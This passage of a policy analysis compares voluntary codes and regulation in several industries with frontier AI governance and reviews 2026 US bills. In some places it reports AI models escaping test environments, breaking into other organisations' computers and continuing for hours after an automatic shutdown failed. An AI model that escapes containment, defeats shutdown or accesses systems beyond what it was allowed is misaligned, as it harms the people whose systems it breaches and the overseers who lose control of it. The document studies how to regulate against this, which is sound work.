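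The industry met the new target two years early, with an average of about 127 grams in 2013. From 2007 to 2013 emissions fell by about 3.7 per cent a year, three times as fast as before. High fuel prices, a recession and new national taxes on polluting cars all helped, so the regulation does not account for the whole difference. But the change began as soon as the law became likely, as it did with the soft drinks levy.

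The official figures came from laboratory tests that became steadily less realistic. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars on the road emitted about 9 per cent more than their test results in 2001 and about 42 per cent more in 2015. Between those years the official average fell by 50 grams, from about 170 to 120, but the average adjusted for this gap fell by only 15, from about 185 to 170. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, for example by fitting low-resistance tyres and exploiting tolerances in the procedure. The law did change carmakers' behaviour, but more than two-thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road. The EU began to introduce a stricter test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their actual fuel use.

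Governments can relax statutory targets too. In 2025, when several carmakers were likely to miss that year's tighter limit, the EU let them meet it as an average over three years.

### The EU's codes on disinformation

The EU's disinformation codes are the closest legal parallel to its AI code, because both began as optional promises and later became a recognised way to meet statutory duties. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first disinformation code in October 2018, after scandals over foreign interference and the misuse of personal data in elections. They promised to close fake accounts, label political advertising and stop advertisements from funding disinformation. The Commission had warned that it might regulate if the results were poor, so the code was another level 2 pledge made under threat.

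The companies wrote their own progress reports and chose what to count. If a platform announced that it had removed two million fake accounts, readers could not judge the figure without knowing how many remained. In its 2020 assessment, the Commission criticized inconsistent reporting and a lack of common definitions and indicators. It could not tell how well the code was working, which also made it hard to say that any company had broken its commitments.

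A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 specific measures and 34 signatories. It was meant to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Those duties began to apply in August 2023, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023 and faced no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, warned that its obligations remained, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company that December. In December 2025, 31 months after X left the code, the Commission fined it €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine was for breaching duties that still bound X after it left the code, not for leaving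 or for disinformation as such.

In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised the code under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. This moved it to level 4. The annual independent audits that the largest platforms must commission now also cover the commitments they have accepted under the code.

Some companies responded by promising less. Signatories choose which commitments to accept, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop those on fact-checking before the code gained its new status. Democracy Reporting International, a research group, found that the large platforms had cut the number of measures they accepted by nearly a third. A company that expects an audit has good reason to withdraw promises it has not been keeping, and if that is what happened, the public lost little. The changing political climate may also explain the timing,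 since Meta was abandoning fact-checkers in the United States that same month. Even so, the episode is a warning to anyone strengthening an optional code that companies can reduce their commitments before the change takes effect.

The codes' effect on disinformation itself is unknown. The first pilot measurement across platforms appeared in 2023, five years after the first code, and found that X had the highest share of disinformation in the search results it sampled. A 2025 study used different methods and put the share at about 20 per cent for TikTok, which had signed, and about 11 per cent for X. Neither result can show whether the codes made a difference, because there is no measurement from 2018 for comparison. Disinformation is also harder to measure than carbon dioxide emissions because people disagree about what counts as disinformation.

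### Boeing's certification of its own aircraft

Aircraft certification was at level 6 long before Boeing designed the 737 MAX. No airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to do much of the work on its behalf. In 2011 the National Commission listed aviation's private engineering representatives alongside INPO as examples of industry self-policing.

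From 2009 Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose the people in it. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 employees. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to make the MAX seem as much like older 737s as possible. It was competing with a new Airbus, and airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. At first the software could move the tail's horizontal surface by only 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and important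 FAA officials did not learn of the change or grasp what it meant. The software relied on a single sensor, and pilots' manuals did not mention it.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a repair the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the EU and others had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

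Delegation was not the only cause, because Boeing also withheld information from FAA officials who were doing their own part of the work. Delegation does not always fail, either. Manufacturers' employees did much of the checking on American airliners, and no crash of one killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. Boeing's arrangement was risky because the checkers worked for managers whose aircraft was behind a competitor's. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents saw a potential for undue pressure. INPO's visiting inspectors, by contrast, come from other companies, which an accident at the plant would also hurt.

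Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people in a manufacturer's certification unit, and it may not delegate approval of certain new safety-critical features until it has examined them. The law also penalises managers who pressure the unit's staff. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from signing off individual MAX aircraft as they left the factory, and let it resume some of that work only in September 2025. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. The FAA had such powers before the MAX accidents, but used them more firmly afterwards.

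### Disasters, threats, inspectors and numbers

| Industry | Earlier arrangement | What led to the change | Later arrangement | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Federal licence (level 6) with little self-policing | Meltdown, 1979 | INPO (level 1) on top of a stricter licence | Large improvement, with no way to separate INPO's share from the NRC's |
| Electricity | NERC's voluntary standards (level 1) | Blackout, 2003 | Mandatory standards (level 5) | Real penalties; too few large blackouts to judge |
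| Cars | Carmakers' pledge (level 2) | Missed target | Emissions regulation (level 5) | Target met early in tests, with a much smaller gain on the road |
| Disinformation | Code of 2018 (level 2) | Weak reporting and a new statute | Recognised code (level 4) over binding duties | Unknown |
| Aircraft | FAA approval (level 6), largely delegated | Two crashes, 2018 and 2019 | FAA approval with closer supervision | Too early to judge |

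Disasters made governments act faster. Congress passed the electricity law two years after the blackout and the aviation law 21 months after the second MAX crash. The EU took 11 years to replace the carmakers' pledge with a regulation, and nearly seven to turn the first disinformation code into one with legal standing. But laws that follow a disaster tend to address that disaster. The first electricity standards dealt with the kind of failure that had started the blackout in Ohio, and power plant owners in Texas had no binding rule about cold weather until after people had died there.

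In both European cases, companies faced the threat of a law from the beginning and still fell short. The threat was remote and applied to the whole industry, so no single company could avert it by behaving well. The NRC's threat was immediate and specific to a nuclear plant, which may explain why INPO's private grades influenced companies more than a published emissions target did. The carmakers moved fastest once each had its own target and could calculate the cost of missing it.

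Expert inspectors helped only when they were independent of the managers they judged. INPO hired people who knew as much as the plants' own engineers and sent them to other companies' sites. Boeing's certification staff were just as expert, but Boeing controlled their careers. The FAA was independent of Boeing but had too few people to make use of that independence.

Measurable outcomes made the move from voluntary rules to law easier. The carmakers could not dispute that they had missed their target of 140 with a result of 154, which made the case for a law easy to win. NERC had already written its rules as measurable standards when Congress acted, so FERC could approve most of them within two years. The disinformation codes had no agreed measure, and after seven years their supporters and critics could still argue about whether they had worked. Companies can also improve a measured number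 without improving the outcome to match, as happened with the carmakers' test results, so someone has to keep checking the number against real-world conditions.

These histories overrepresent failures of voluntary rules, because governments seldom replace rules that work and few people write books about them. The nuclear case partly offsets this bias, but it is also the one in which companies had the most to fear from the state.

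## Whether the lessons carry over to AI developers

American nuclear plant operators policed themselves well with a strong regulator behind them, and European carmakers cut emissions fastest once each had its own numerical target. AI developers may not respond the same way. That depends on how many firms there are, whether one firm's accident hurts the others, whether officials can measure results, whether inspectors understand the technology, whether firms can move abroad, and how quickly the technology changes.

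### Few firms with a partly shared fate

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten American companies develop frontier AI. A government can supervise that few companies individually. The EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit could station seven people at each of five developers, though its staff would have time for little else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that at this scale, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

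The AI industry is poorly suited to peer inspection, which INPO relied on in the nuclear industry. Most electricity companies had local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by showing one another their plants. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one to inspect the other would see its most valuable secrets.

An accident at one AI developer does cause political trouble for the rest. On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would also affect its rivals. The FRONTIER Act would set federal safety rules for frontier developers. One of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen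 Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, ten members from both parties urged House leaders to act because of the attack on Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The incident strengthened the case for the FRONTIER Act but did not prompt it, since its sponsors had published a draft of its main provisions in June.

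AI developers have less at stake commercially in one another's safety than reactor owners do. A customer who leaves one developer after a scandal can go straight to another, and no law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners must. They have reason to fear a law that would apply to all of them, but little incentive to discipline each other. An AI version of INPO would probably need even more state support than the original had.

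### Measurement and inspection

The EU could fine carmakers by the gram because it had an emissions figure for every new car. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and about which results should cause alarm. A regulator also cannot set a lower target for catastrophes each year, because the aim is to have none.

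The FRONTIER Act would ask assessors to judge an outcome anyway. They would check whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In a simplified form, a model passes when

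B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model's expected benefit is $20 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent. An assessor who estimated 0.1 per cent would pass it easily, while one who estimated 10 per cent would fail it, and no record of past catastrophes could settle which of them was right.

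Poor measurement weakens the case for copying the carmakers' automatic fines and strengthens the case for inspectors who can see inside a company and exercise judgement. Such inspectors are scarce. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a shortage of technical expertise in government, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for checking developers does not yet exist either. The advocacy group wants the government to do the checking first, then gradually hand it to government-approved private firms.

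A strict requirement can also fail because there are too few inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate a model before release. The centre could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. With too few staff, the centre would impose a short delay and learn little. This is a reason not to rely on any legal power to inspect until a government has hired people who can use it.

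### Moving abroad and moving quickly

Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company can relocate abroad by moving its headquarters and renting computing power there. But moving would not free it from the many laws, including the EU AI Act, that apply based on where a company sells its product. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company that has trained a frontier model and operates in American interstate or foreign commerce, wherever its offices are. Europe's emissions rules similarly applied to new cars registered in the EU, even if they were built elsewhere.

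The threat to leave is therefore a weak objection to duties tied to sales, but a stronger one to limits on training and internal testing, because a company that has not yet released a model may have no customers to lose. The break-ins of 2026 happened at this pre-release stage. A country can enforce a law on development only against developers it has some power over, so such a law depends more on agreement with other countries than the electricity or aviation rules did.

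The histories are less reassuring for AI because it develops faster. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that aviation had decades to develop standards, whereas AI regularly goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years. The American electricity industry didn't have enforceable standards until nearly four years after the 2003 blackout. If a rule took that long after an AI incident, it would probably arrive several generations of models too late.

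Wildeford also doubts that governments can safely wait for a disaster before legislating. In 1911 a dam collapsed in Austin, Pennsylvania, killing 78 people, and the state responded with its first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from in this way. Rapid change in AI is thus a reason to legislate earlier than governments did for other industries, and to keep technical details that will soon be out of date out of the law.

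### Why one rule rarely gets the credit

Even if developers become more careful, it will be hard to say which level of state involvement was responsible, because the same few companies have been subject to several levels at once since 2026.

Suppose a developer hires an outside safety auditor in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has set a deadline of 31 December for doing so. The EU code already calls for signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. The company might also want an auditor because its models broke into someone else's computers last summer. Any of these reasons could lead it to sign the same contract in the same month.

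Documents present the same difficulty. The website TensorFeed describes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as mapped to both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so a new safeguard in it could be a response to either law. The legal form of a request also doesn't show why a company agreed to it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the White House's testing scheme as a system of soft compliance. In her view, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security (reported by Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

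The chemical industry studies got around such problems by comparing companies inside a scheme with companies outside it. A few similar comparisons are possible for AI. Gao reported that the White House tests cover only closed models, and that officials told companies on 4 August that they would not test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for the time being. If closed models began to reach the public a few weeks later than before and open-weight models did not, the tests would be a plausible cause. But if the open-weight models were also less capable, their developers would have less reason to delay release, regardless of the tests.

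Requirements that differ between laws are better evidence of which law changed a developer's behaviour. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is much shorter than California's usual one, so a developer that reorganised its staff to meet it would probably be doing so because of the EU. Similarly, if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it and companies' frameworks soon became vaguer, that would be good evidence that the law had constrained them. This method works best for paperwork, because a decision to delay a model can have many causes and few instruments specify precisely when a company must delay one.

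### Evidence first or principles first

Experts who broadly agree about the dangers still disagree about how much to put into law now. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. Ziosi and colleagues see disclosure laws such as SB 53 as a way out, because they start producing evidence before anyone has to settle on detailed safety rules.

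The approach depends on the law collecting the right evidence, but SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most informative incidents of the year. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must make sure the government hears about enough serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and they do not expect SB 53 to be the last law on the subject. The remaining disagreement is about how long to gather evidence before imposing stricter duties. The case for waiting is weaker now that several companies' models have escaped their tests over the summer.

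Schuett and colleagues' plan to start with broad principles and add specific rules later would go further than disclosure, because the principles would be compulsory. It rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing fast
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
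- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires

If these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues write, a "more rules-heavy approach might be preferable". The assumptions about regulators are the most awkward, because the plan relies on officials to oversee companies closely, yet Schuett and colleagues concede that officials know too little. They therefore urge governments to build up their capacity quickly, and they allow for some specific rules from the start. One candidate is a rule requiring a reliable way to cut off a model during training, since OpenAI's September escape continued for hours after its automatic shutdown failed. Regulators could require and test such a shutdown without a complete theory of AI risk.

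### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models. Most American proposals have used training compute to decide which models to cover, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though training it almost certainly took fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10^26.

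Computing power is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and the law must specify whether that computing counts towards the second model's total, and how to count training runs that fail and restart. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the limit.

A threshold based on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing would avoid much of this. It would also let regulators examine work not specific to one model, such as how a company guards secret training methods or detects sabotage by its own staff. The 2026 break-ins strengthen the case for a spending threshold, since a rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale would have come too late. But a small company could train a dangerous model, or modify one that somebody else has released, without spending enough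 to be covered.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. To count as "large", a developer must have trained a model above 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million in three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending could qualify, although it would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

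### Whether voluntary practice should come first

Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments let governments find out which practices work before requiring them. He cites America's National Environmental Policy Act as a cautionary example of badly designed law. Reviews under the act have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would help the environment.

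Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies normally do. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a company that skipped the test would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. An injured person might then win damages from that company, even if it had never signed a pledge.

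Wildeford recognises that companies can abandon a practice before it becomes law or custom. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He sees the same collective-action problem that Anthropic later cited when it dropped its promise to pause, and he expects that governments will eventually need binding rules.

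The case for experimenting first was strongest in 2023, when hardly anyone had written a safety framework. By late 2026 companies had several years of experience with frameworks, evaluations and incident reports, and that experience now supports putting those practices into law. It is less useful for judging newer ideas, such as a legal limit on how fast a company's models may improve.

Legislators can reduce the risk of entrenching bad rules by scheduling reviews. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum standards for frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. But it would allow them only to raise the thresholds. If better methods allowed developers to train a dangerous model with less computing power, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

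### What the companies want

The leading companies took different positions in the summer of 2026, as Gao described. OpenAI wanted uniform national rules to replace differing state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed getting California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, then asking Congress to adopt them nationally. He argued that differing state laws are hard to enforce and take resources from safety research. His plan would keep regulation at level 5. OpenAI had asked for stricter regulation in May 2023, when Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models.

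Anthropic called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government power to block high-risk models, which is level 6. It opposed overriding state safety laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong. xAI and OpenAI supported Dario Amodei's September call for slower development (White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, was more cautious about state power. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy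 group Encode, complained that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state frontier laws and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic also understandably wanted a judge involved, since the government had shut down its best models in June without a hearing. But a court case could take far longer than releasing a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

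Google proposed an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Under the proposal, matters such as child safety and copyright would be dealt with by updating existing laws. The proposed body resembles INPO, but INPO's members also needed a federal licence to operate. If audits remained voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could stop taking part.

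Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defended open-weight models and opposed early restrictions on models themselves. They argue that open models increase competition, help defenders find security flaws and prevent a few closed companies from controlling the market. These benefits are real, and rules that only the richest companies could afford to follow would put them at risk. But the government cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so officials who need to stop an open-weight model must do so before its release. The usual preference for acting only after something goes wrong is therefore hardest to defend for open-weight models.

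### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. The earlier ones would have replaced state frontier laws, while the newest would leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Status | Level | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 5 | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
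| FRONTIER Act, original | Introduced in the House, July | 5, with emergency powers at 6 | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | On the table in early December | 5, with power to block at 6 | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text published when reported in September | 5, with power to block at 6 | Overrides state AI laws |
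| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November, then a discussion draft | 6 | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill in early December | 6 | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalise" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the existing minimum into a national maximum.

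The sponsors developed the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The original version would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum fine, a violation lasting more than ten days would cost more than complying with the $10 million safety requirement in the earlier example. The largest developers would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, with access to unredacted records. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

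The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. No federal body could use another power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still argue that an export control order rested on different grounds, but June's improvised procedure would be harder to repeat.

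This design addresses much of Anthropic's complaint about the June order while still letting officials act first in an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers would otherwise decide whether a model's benefits justified releasing it, and noted that the override of state laws had no expiry date. Trahan later revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues.

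In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government could block some models and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power officials should have and who should run the tests.

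Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft that followed would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Officials could limit how fast a company's models improved and require a given amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

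Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary licensing system. It would require approval before release but rely on independent organisations for verification. The SAFE AI Act covers more of a company's internal work, so it could apply to escapes like those of 2026.

Neither is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after enactment. A developer that released a major model every three months would release six in that time. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so the Secretary might have to use it before the evaluators and safety standards meant to inform the decision were in place.
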